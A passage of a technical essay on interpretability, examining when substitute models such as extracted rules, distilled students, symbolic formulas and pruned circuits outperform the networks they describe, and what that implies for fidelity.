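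The argument for separating accuracy from fidelity is that rules cannot have both on a test case the network gets wrong. Repeating the mistake lowers their accuracy, and correcting it lowers their fidelity. Zhou concluded that when the aim is to understand the network, rules that outperform it are "not desirable", because they cannot show how it works.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict only where the network is wrong. In the promoter figures, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3 percent of cases. With only two possible answers, one of them is right whenever they disagree, so their accuracies imply that the network was right on 8.65 percent of all cases and the tree on 5.65 percent. Correcting the tree on the 8.65 percent would raise both its accuracy, to 96.25 percent, and its fidelity, to 94.35 percent. On the remaining 5.65 percent, the tree cannot be both accurate and faithful, and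 copying the network there as well would lower its accuracy to 90.6 percent.

Zhou's conclusion is too broad when the gain is small. Rules that are one point more accurate than a network and agree with it on 98 percent of cases still describe most of its behaviour. But where the rules correct the network's mistakes, users can't learn about those mistakes from the rules.

Zhou also held that anyone who has a more accurate method than the network should use that method. Cynthia Rudin later made a similar argument against explaining black boxes after the fact.

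A substitute fitted to the true outcomes can reproduce a black box's predictions more closely than one fitted to the predictions themselves. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) found an example in *When stakes are high*, using a gradient boosting machine, a sum of many small decision trees, that predicted how many claims each customer would make on a car insurance policy. They measured how the average prediction changed with each feature, grouped feature values that had similar effects, and fitted a transparent model with these groups to the actual claims. Across six insurance portfolios, this model reproduced 90 percent of the variance in the black box's predictions on average, compared with 75 percent for a linear model and 78 percent for a small tree, both fitted directly to those predictions.

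The models differed in form as well as in target. The grouped model could express curves and interactions that the linear model could not, and Henckaerts and colleagues had limited the tree to four levels. On one portfolio the linear model had the higher fidelity, 89 percent against 86. But the result shows that fitting to the truth need not reduce fidelity when the black box is accurate and the substitute has a suitable form. The grouped model came close to the black box but never beat it.

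### Student networks that outperform identical teachers

In *knowledge distillation*, researchers train a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. The student is usually smaller. If it has the same design as the teacher, it could copy the teacher perfectly, so any gain in accuracy can't come from the student being too simple to express the teacher's errors.

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues found such gains in image classifiers. They started each student from new random weights and trained it on its teacher's output probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, all four students with the DenseNet design made fewer errors than their teachers. The error rates fell from 18.25 to 16.95 percent, 17.69 to 16.69, 17.16 to 16.36, and 16.87 to 16.00. On the easier CIFAR-10 benchmark, however, three of eight students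 did slightly worse than their teachers.

These students were not trained directly on the correct labels, and adding the labels to their training made the four DenseNet students less accurate. This resembles Goldberg's result, but here the students still got the correct answers indirectly, through the teacher. Furlanello and colleagues note that teachers generally reach 100 percent accuracy on the CIFAR training images, so the teacher's top answer on those images was nearly always the correct label.

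Another experiment in the paper resembles Dawes's test with random weights. A teacher's output includes probabilities for the wrong classes, and these could help the student by showing, for example, that an image of a wolf looks more like a dog than a lorry. Furlanello and colleagues shuffled all the probabilities except the highest. The four students still beat their teachers, with error rates of 17.84, 17.43, 16.84 and 16.34 percent. They kept between about a quarter and three fifths of the gain, depending on the network. That part of the gain did not depend on the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other, though it may have depended on the teacher's confidence, which shuffling preserves.

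Three years later, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* measured how closely such students match their teachers. Teachers with a small design, ResNet-20, classified 70.5 percent of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and students of the same design agreed with them on only 77 percent. When the teacher was an ensemble of five larger networks, the best training recipe reached 86 percent agreement. Some of this agreement doesn't come from copying, since networks that are often right will often agree. To find out how much, the researchers also compared the original teacher with students trained on a different one. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

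The students had the capacity to match their teachers, but they copied them poorly because training from random weights settled on a different solution. Even on the images used for training, a ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 79 percent after 300 passes through the data and on 83 percent after 5,000. When the researchers set the student's starting weights to a mixture containing at least 37.5 percent of the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent.

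The gain in accuracy depended on this failure to match the teacher. When student and teacher were both ResNet-56, a larger design, adding synthetic training images raised the student's agreement with the teacher and lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's. On a simple digit-recognition task, students agreed with their teachers on over 99 percent of test images and were no more accurate. So the better students were different networks, trained on similar information, that happened to make fewer mistakes, rather than copies of their teachers' computation with the errors filtered out.

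Later work has qualified these findings. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) reports that averaging the predictions of a teacher and its successive students gives worse results than averaging networks trained independently from scratch. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds a strong positive correlation, on small datasets, between fidelity to an identical teacher and the benefit of distillation, although fidelity falls short of 100 percent. Students can also beat identical teachers outside image classification. In *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), networks that predict the forces between atoms had an error of 0.083 electronvolts per ångström, against 0.092 for their teachers. These students trained on both the true data and the teacher's outputs, and outperformed their teachers only after the researchers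 varied the weight of each during training.

Agreement between models that are both usually right can also mislead researchers who study one language model as a stand-in for another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Across pairs of models, one model's confidence accounted for a median of 72 percent of the variation in the other's. For the changes in confidence when one sentence of the prompt was removed at a time, the median was only 45 percent, so models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences.

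Much of the agreement on answers came from the questions themselves. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, one model accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the other across all questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, the figure fell to 42 percent for one answer and 35 percent for the other. The gap between agreement on answers and agreement on sentences also narrowed in these comparisons, and it reversed on questions both models got right. A fidelity score that pools all the questions therefore credits a substitute for answering correctly, even if it learned nothing specific about the original.

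### High fidelity without the network's advantage

A substitute can also have high fidelity and still miss what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh studied this with a *linearity score*, which is the fidelity of the best linear copy g of a network f:

λ(f) = 1 − E(f − g)² / Var(f).

The score is 1 if the network is exactly linear and 0 if the best linear copy does no better than a constant.

Eshbaugh first checked the linearity score on artificial data, where the target was x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network explained 98 percent of the variance in the target. Because the curve is symmetric about zero, the best straight line through it is flat, so the linear copy explained almost none of the variance and the linearity score was also about zero. The low fidelity correctly indicated that the copy had missed the shape of the curve.

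There was no such warning with the medical insurance data. The copy had a fidelity of 0.92, but it explained less of the variance in charges than a linear model fitted directly to them. The network itself had explained only 9 points more than that linear model. The small part of a network's output that a copy misses can contain everything the network learned beyond the linear trend.

On the data used for fitting, no linear copy of a network can have a lower squared error than a linear model fitted directly to the true values, since the direct model is by definition the best linear model for that data. If both are least-squares fits to the same data, the copy's mean squared error equals the direct model's plus the mean square of the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. A linear copy can therefore outperform its network on that data only if the direct model does too. This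 limit doesn't apply to the highest income band of the housing data, which Eshbaugh left out of the fitting.

In the insurance result, the copy left 33 percent of the variance unexplained and the direct model left 22 percent. If the relation above held on the test data, this 11-point difference would be the linear part of the network's error, which was only 13 points in total. It would be strange for a trained network to leave that much error when a simple linear correction could remove it. More likely, the copy was not the best linear fit on the test data, so the figures may exaggerate how much accuracy an ideal linear copy would lose.

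TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the correct labels. This is consistent with the same limit, which assumes a perfect fit to ample data. C4.5 had only the training examples, while TREPAN could use the network to label as many more as it needed. When data are scarce, a network can help to find a better simple model than the data alone would yield, which is what Zhou meant by rule extraction using networks.

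### A formula fitted to a graph network's messages

TREPAN uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, instead fitted formulas to signals inside a network, so there is more reason to think their formulas describe how the network works.

They used graph networks, which suit systems of interacting objects. For every pair of neighbouring objects, one part of the network (the message function) computes a list of numbers, called a message, from the properties of both. The network adds up the messages that each object receives, and another part (the node function) turns the total into a prediction for that object. The design has the same structure as Newtonian mechanics, where the forces on a particle add up and determine its acceleration. But the network is trained only to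 predict the accelerations, so the messages don't have to be forces.

To test whether the messages were forces anyway, Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles under known laws and trained networks in several ways. The standard network had messages of 100 numbers. Another had a bottleneck that limited messages to as many numbers as the space had dimensions. A third had 100 numbers and a penalty that pushed them towards zero unless they were useful. The researchers then took the message components that varied most and calculated how much of their variance a weighted sum of the true forces could explain. These are some of the results for two-dimensional simulations, where 1 means all of the variance.

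| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gravity-like, inverse square | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

All of these networks learned to predict accelerations produced by the same laws. The correct force law describes the messages of the bottleneck networks almost perfectly, but it hardly describes the main message components of the standard networks at all. The standard networks may encode the forces another way, perhaps spread over many components. The penalty worked for springs and gravity but failed for charges. So even when a formula is the true law of the system, researchers have to check whether it describes what happens inside each network.

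To get formulas from the messages, the researchers used *symbolic regression*, which searches through combinations of arithmetic operations for a short expression that fits the data well. It recovered the correct law for several of the simulations. The search is feasible because the network splits the problem into a message function and a node function, which can be searched for separately. If each has a billion candidates, that means searching two billion candidates in all, instead of a billion times a billion for the pair together.

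The researchers then turned to a problem with no known exact formula. A dark matter halo is a clump of dark matter held together by gravity, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the surroundings of a halo are, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The trained network's messages contained only one informative number, and symbolic regression led to this formula:

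density excess = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇).

Here M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, the sum runs over the neighbours, and the C's are constants. With the constants fitted to the data, the average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists designed by hand.

To test generalisation, Cranmer and colleagues set aside the 20 percent of halos in the densest surroundings and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. They obtained a formula of the same form.

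| Average absolute error | Network | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halos used for training | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| Densest 20 percent, left out | 0.142 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate on the training halos than the network it came from. The network's error more than doubled on the densest halos, while the formula's rose by a tenth.

The formula may explain the physics, but it cannot closely describe the network in the densest regions. Its average error there is 0.053 lower than the network's, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average. The network's poor extrapolation is part of its behavior, and someone who used the formula to predict that behavior would wrongly expect the network to perform well in these regions.

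The researchers took the form of the final formula from the network. They first fitted its constants to the network's messages, but after assembling the pieces they refitted them to the simulation data. They had good reason to do this, since small errors in each piece could otherwise add up. But refitting to the data draws the formula towards the density values and, where the network is wrong, away from the network.

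A claim that the formula explains the network would need different evidence. The constants would have to come from the network's own messages, and the formula would have to predict messages that the search had not used. Replacing the message function with the formula should then leave the network's outputs almost unchanged, including its mistakes on the densest halos. A further test would be to change one neighbour's mass and check that the network's prediction changes as the formula implies.

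A claim about the physics needs none of this. It would gain support if the formula predicted halos in new simulations without refitting, or if someone derived it from the theory of gravity. The formula's success in the densest regions is evidence of this kind. The same form also recurred when the network had trained on only part of the data. A quirk of one trained network would be unlikely to appear twice, so the recurrence is also evidence, though weaker, and the search's preference for short formulas could also have produced it. On the evidence in the paper, the halo formula is a promising description of the simulated universe and a partial description of the network that led to it.

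### Clinical models with planted flaws

Someone checking whether a model is safe to use is looking for its mistakes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an auditor who can only query a model can find them. They took the records of a trial with 19,435 stroke patients, trained eight models on the roughly 11,700 who had entered it first, and kept the later patients for testing. Four models predicted death within six months, and four predicted death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model, which gave them 32 models, 24 of them flawed.

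Each flaw was a term added to the model's output in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the bad outcome). Some flaws lowered the predicted risk of a subgroup by 1.0 log-odds. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, or made the predicted risk jump or drop by 1.0 log-odds at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, and its only tool was a calculator that could also run the audited model on any inputs. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report but did not identify the flawed models. It audited each model three times, each time writing a formula to reproduce the model's output. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6 percent of the variance in the model's log-odds and were off by 0.126 log-odds. A simpler formula fitted by conventional means accounted for 95.9 percent and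 was off by 0.186. The language model's formulas were somewhat harder to read because they were longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the simpler ones.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models, and listed it first in 68 of those 69. All three misses were on the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws. The auditor also raised many other complaints, and 60 percent of those that could be checked failed the test fixed in advance. Most of the complaints that failed described something real but small, such as minor steps in the output of tree-based models.

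A substitute can have excellent average fidelity and still omit the flaw the auditor needs to find. Suppose a substitute reproduces the clean model perfectly but leaves out the planted flaw. Some of the flaws lowered a subgroup's risk by 1.0 log-odds, and each affected between 6 and 13 percent of patients. The substitute would therefore differ from the flawed model by only 0.06 to 0.13 log-odds on average, which is about as good as the auditor's formulas, or better. One of the reversed risk factors, unconsciousness, affected about 1 percent of patients but changed their log-odds by 3.85, a factor of about 47 in the odds. Omitting that flaw would add only about 0.04 to the average error.

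Judging substitutes by how well they predict patient outcomes would make matters worse, because it would favor substitutes that hide the model's flaws. Liu and Yang did not score the formulas on patient outcomes, but the likely result is clear because the clean models had learned from real patients, while the planted flaws had no basis in the outcomes. Suppose 60 percent of a group of patients die or become dependent, and the clean model predicts this correctly. A planted flaw of −1.0 log-odds lowers the prediction to about 36 percent. The flawed model's expected task loss for this group is then 0.796 nats, compared with 0.673 for a substitute that smooths the flaw away. An auditor who chose the substitute with the lower task loss would miss the flaw and report that the model estimates these patients' risk correctly.

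## A small network for modular addition that improves when parts of it are deleted

Liu and Yang knew which parts of their models were flaws because they had added the flaws themselves. In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance which parts are noise, so the denoising interpretation is hard to check. The best evidence for it comes from a small network that learned modular addition. Researchers worked out most of its algorithm, and when they deleted nearly everything else, the loss fell.

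### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) on addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 50 and 70 the answer is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

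The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen, so it had evidently memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this generalisation long after memorisation *grokking*.

The network had learned to turn addition into rotation, as a clock does. On a clock face, 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours are another 90. The total of 390 degrees is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network likewise gives each number a an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sine and cosine of the angle, and multiplies them to get the angle of the sum:

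cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

with a similar formula for the sine. The last layer then gives every possible answer c a score, or *logit*, based on

cos(w(a + b − c)).

This wave equals 1 at the right answer and is lower everywhere else, but sometimes only slightly. The network therefore adds the waves for five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here are the waves for 50 + 70 at three candidate answers, without the somewhat different weights the network gives them.

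| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 112 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 104 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14 alone, the two wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, but with all five frequencies they score far below it. A weighted sum of the waves at these five frequencies accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits.

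### Which deletions lower the loss

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted or simplified parts of the trained network. They used a Fourier transform to rewrite the logits as a sum of 12,769 waves in a and b, then kept only the 40 that belong to the key frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.41 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 |
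| Replace the logits with a fitted sum of the five waves | 0.47 |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 0.55 |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that feed the five waves | 1.19 |
| Replace a curve in the attention layer with a straight line | 2.12 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.48 |
| Remove the connection that bypasses the neurons | 9.12 |

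Deleting all the frequencies except the key ones at once lowered the loss by 70 percent. Deleting those other frequencies one at a time did no harm, while deleting any one of the key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Deleting the ten directions and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

Four more networks with different random starting weights gave similar results. In the same units, their losses fell from 2.05–2.33 to 0.55–0.62 when only the key frequencies remained. Without them, the losses were between 6.5 and 11 nats.

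A network that is always right can lower its loss by scaling up its logits. Scaling cannot explain these gains, because deleting the other frequencies does not change the size of the key ones.

But the gains are tiny. The loss on a wrong answer is at least 0.69 nats, so a single mistake would have raised the average loss more than 200-fold. The network and its cleaned-up version must therefore both be right on every pair, and the cleaned-up version is only more confident. Nanda and colleagues treat the bypass connection as unimportant, although removing it nearly quadruples the loss, because the loss is so small to begin with. By that standard, the 70 percent gain is unimportant too.

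The gain does not always recur. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained four networks of each of two designs on the same task. Keeping only the parts that belong to the algorithm raised the average loss from 0.000016 to 0.0069 nats in one design, and from 0.00000027 to 0.021 in the other. Because these are averages, a single network with a missed frequency could account for much of the rise. Even so, the improvement from deletion is less general than the five networks in the first study suggest.

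### Why the leftovers hurt

Leftovers can raise the loss even if they are unrelated to the right answer. At such low losses, the loss on a pair shrinks exponentially as the gap between the right answer's logit and the others grows, so narrowing the gap on one pair adds more loss than widening it equally on another removes. If the leftovers shifted the gap at random with a standard deviation of 1.55, they would multiply the average loss by about e^(1.55²/2) ≈ 3.3. That factor matches the improvement Nanda and colleagues got by keeping only the key frequencies.

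Some of the leftovers probably come from memorisation. Weights that fit individual training pairs also add arbitrary amounts to the logits of unseen pairs. In *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, an earlier write-up of the project, Nanda proposes that the network deletes these remnants late in training, but admits not understanding how it memorises. Nobody has identified the memorised part directly, so it is defined only as whatever the waves do not account for.

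The network's random starting weights are another source early in training, but probably not by the end. Training included *weight decay*, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. At the settings used, it shrinks a weight by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,000 epochs unless something rebuilds it, so random values that did nothing for the training pairs would have practically vanished by epoch 10,000. The starting weights do have a lasting effect on the choice of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds, in a simpler two-layer network, that they determine which frequency each neuron ends up with.

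Other leftovers may be by-products of the algorithm. The network's neurons use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They cannot multiply exactly, so the network approximates products by combining many neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built from such waves with random offsets gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. With only 512 neurons, some error remains. Deleting that error makes the substitute's multiplication more accurate than the network's, so the substitute omits a real limitation of the network's computation.

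### The cleanup phase

Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to follow the algorithm during training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the key-frequency waves for the sum a + b. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Excluded loss should be low if the network relies on memorisation and high if it relies on the waves.

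Training went through three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised, and excluded loss fell together with training loss. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was already building the wave algorithm, although the loss on unseen pairs stayed high. In the *cleanup* phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and became concentrated in a few frequencies, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped.

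So grokking happened after the algorithm had formed, when the network lost the memorised part. The wave algorithm reaches the same training loss as memorisation with less total weight, so weight decay favours it. These networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions).

Before cleanup, keeping only the key frequencies improved the network's accuracy as well as its confidence. This is better evidence for denoising than the tiny gain in the finished network.

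### A test by further training

Cleanup suggests that researchers could test any cleaned-up substitute by building it from the current network, then training the network further to see whether it moves towards the substitute. If it does, there is good reason to believe the substitute kept a computation the network was really using, since the network went on to drop the same parts that the researchers deleted.

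The modular addition network largely passes. During cleanup, it became more like the version with only the key frequencies, although it had already learned the training pairs and never trained on the unseen ones.

But it is only weak evidence for the substitute as an explanation that the network's outputs move closer to it. As the network improves, its outputs also move closer to a table of correct answers, which outperforms a half-trained network too. We have to look inside the network to test the explanation. Here the relevant evidence is that the weights are concentrated in a few frequencies, which a table of answers would not predict. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) offers a related measure, the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in the network's hidden features that depends only on a + b. It can change while the loss stays flat.

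Another problem is that Nanda and colleagues used hindsight, taking the key frequencies from the finished network and applying them to earlier versions. Barez and colleagues note that this is typical of such measures. A fair test would fix the substitute before the further training begins. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) aims to go further and compute, before training starts, where it will end. It studies networks that combine permutations, and its construction uses only the multiplication table and the way the permutations rearrange the inputs.

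The outcome also depends on how training continues. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation of grokking as competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, with weight decay favouring them to different degrees. This explanation correctly predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too little data. The same wave-only version could therefore pass the test with one training set and fail it with another. Nanda's write-up also mentions an unexplained shift at epoch 43,000 of a longer run, when the wave-only version's loss fell again but the full network's loss on unseen pairs rose.

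The substitute can pass the test and still be a poor description of the network at the time. Just before cleanup, the network was still failing on most unseen pairs, and anyone using the cleaned-up version to predict the network's answers would have missed many of those failures. The memorised part, which was noise only for the unseen pairs, had been producing correct answers on the training pairs for thousands of epochs.

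### Clock and Pizza

The networks in the first study all used variants of the same algorithm, but similar networks can use another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They use the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. When they fixed the attention layer to give both inputs equal weight, the network learned a different algorithm, which they call the "Pizza".

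A Pizza network also places a and b on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them. The direction of that point from the centre reveals the sum. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so the method fails. The logits of the two algorithms for one frequency are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

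The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

With only one circle left, this network answered just 32.8 percent of pairs correctly. The Clock formula for the same circle is always right, because 59 is prime and the wave therefore has only one peak. Substituting the formula would reproduce three quarters of the variance and raise accuracy by 67 points. The gain would come from replacing the network's method with a better one, although it would look like denoising to someone who saw only the scores.

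Transformers with intermediate amounts of attention switched from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some may combine both methods. Many networks with perfect accuracy did not arrange their inputs in circles. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers used circles, as did about 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers.

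The small leftover parts of a Pizza network may once have been useful. Zhong and colleagues found three main circles, each with a fainter companion at a related frequency. The main circles alone gave 99.7 percent accuracy, and the companions alone gave only 16.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the companions had formed early in training to compensate for the Pizza algorithm's weak spots, and that weight decay had since made them largely redundant.

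Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that such faint frequencies still do real work. In a network with fixed attention, the Clock formula fitted the complete logits better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98 percent of the variance compared with 86. But when Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the neurons' output that comes from taking absolute values, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent and the Clock formula 85. The difference came from a second, much weaker frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

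−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

When the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, the Pizza's factor is 0 and −cos(w(a − b)) is 1, so the weak, doubled frequency supports the right answer where the main one fails. Across 151 networks trained with different random seeds, it was the second-strongest frequency in about 84 percent of neurons. Deleting it as noise would remove the network's error correction.

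More recent work questions whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both compute the same geometric map, from a pair of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. Even if these proposals are right, it doesn't follow that the two formulas are interchangeable. The general idea that such networks add using waves on circles has held up well, but researchers still need to check how each network does it and which of its small frequencies are noise.

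### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks in which the network combines two elements of a mathematical group. One such group contains the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Researchers who studied the same networks for this group reached different conclusions.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The comparison uses the character, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Characters for two kinds of matrix explained 84.8 percent of the variance in one network's logits. When the researchers replaced the logits with this approximation, the test loss fell by 70 percent, and they took this as confirmation of the algorithm.

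*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup and reported "completely different conclusions". In this account, each neuron tests a simple fact about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it sends 1 to 5, rather than multiplying matrices. The combined rearrangement sends 1 to 5 only if one rearrangement sends 1 to some intermediate place and the other sends that place to 5. The neuron adds a number for each rearrangement, and the two numbers cancel when the intermediate places match. Together, 25 such tests identify the answer.

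The fall in loss could not have shown which method the network uses, because both methods can produce the same logits. Suppose a network scores each candidate by counting how many of the five objects it puts in the correct place. By a standard result about permutations, that count always equals the character of the main kind of matrix plus 1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so this network would match the matrix formula perfectly without multiplying any matrices. Hoffman's judge presented the same problem, because both a sum and a square root fitted the judge's ratings.

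Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, offer a third account. It uses sets of vectors that the first account's matrices permute, which connects those matrices to the second account's position tests. They tested the account by turning it into a proof about the trained networks.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced this way of grading explanations, using small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The researchers write a program that uses an explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding and takes the longest. A good explanation should shorten the computation while keeping the proven minimum close to the true accuracy.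 According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method assesses accuracy and simplicity together.

Performing better than the network doesn't help an explanation in such a proof. The guarantee is about the original network, so the proof must allow for everything the explanation leaves out, usually by assuming the worst case. The parts of the modular addition network that the explanation leaves out would therefore count against it, even though deleting them lowers the loss. Assuming the worst case can be too harsh. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies errors without any structure as a key obstacle, because they compound in the proof even if they would largely cancel out in practice.

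Yip and colleagues applied the method to their Pizza network and showed that its neurons approximate an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Measured on all inputs, the error of this approximation was 3 to 5 percent. Without running every input, they could prove only that the error was at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. That limit is low enough to show that their account captures something real about the neurons. They attribute the large gap to not fully understanding how the network arranges its rectangles so that the errors partly cancel.

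## Pruned circuits that score above 100 percent

Researchers also delete parts of language models to find out how they work. They look for a small circuit that performs a task about as well as the complete model when everything else is disabled, and occasionally the circuit does better. Unlike with the modular addition network, researchers usually haven't worked out the algorithm before they delete the rest of the model, so a circuit's score is often the main evidence that it is the right one.

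### How researchers test a circuit

The standard test appears in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They treat a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and blocks of neurons, which process each word separately. Its edges are the connections between nodes. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 32,491 edges. Hanna et al. want circuits that contain only 1 to 2 percent of the edges and keep at least 85 percent of the full model's performance.

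The test uses pairs of prompts. "The keys on the cabinet" calls for a plural verb such as "are", and "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". The researchers run the model on the first prompt, but give every edge outside the circuit the value it had on the second. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit alone supplied the information needed to choose the verb.

To compare tasks, they compute a faithfulness score:

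faithfulness score = (m(circuit) − m(ablated)) / (m(model) − m(ablated)).

Here m is a measure of performance, and m(ablated) is its value when researchers ablate everything. A common choice for m is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. A score of 0 means the circuit performs no better than the fully ablated model, and 1, or 100 percent, means it performs as well as the original model. The score exceeds 100 percent when the circuit outperforms the original model on m.

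Other versions exist. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe one that divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, without subtracting a baseline. *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 method for testing claims about which parts of a network matter, uses the loss. It replaces activations with their values on other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the claim is true. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, who introduced *Causal scrubbing*, then calculate

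percent of loss recovered = 100 × (L(scrubbed) − L(shuffled)) / (L(model) − L(shuffled)),

where L(shuffled) is the loss after pairing the model's outputs with the correct answers of randomly chosen other inputs. If that loss is 2.0, the model's is 0.5 and the scrubbed model's is 0.2, the result is 120 percent.

The score also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. Researchers may set an activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. An average removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. If the next word is always a name, the average keeps that information, and the circuit only has to choose the right name. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation.

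### Circuits that outscore the complete model

The most studied task of this kind is indirect object identification. For example, when a sentence about Mary and John visiting a shop breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small by hand. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, compared that circuit with one they had found automatically. For each circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's output on a corrupted prompt. The percentages below come from their logit differences, first by simple division and then with the fully corrupted model's −3.55 as the baseline.

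| Version | Heads kept | Logit difference | Without baseline | With baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.55 | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit found by hand | 26 | 4.11 | 116% | 108% |
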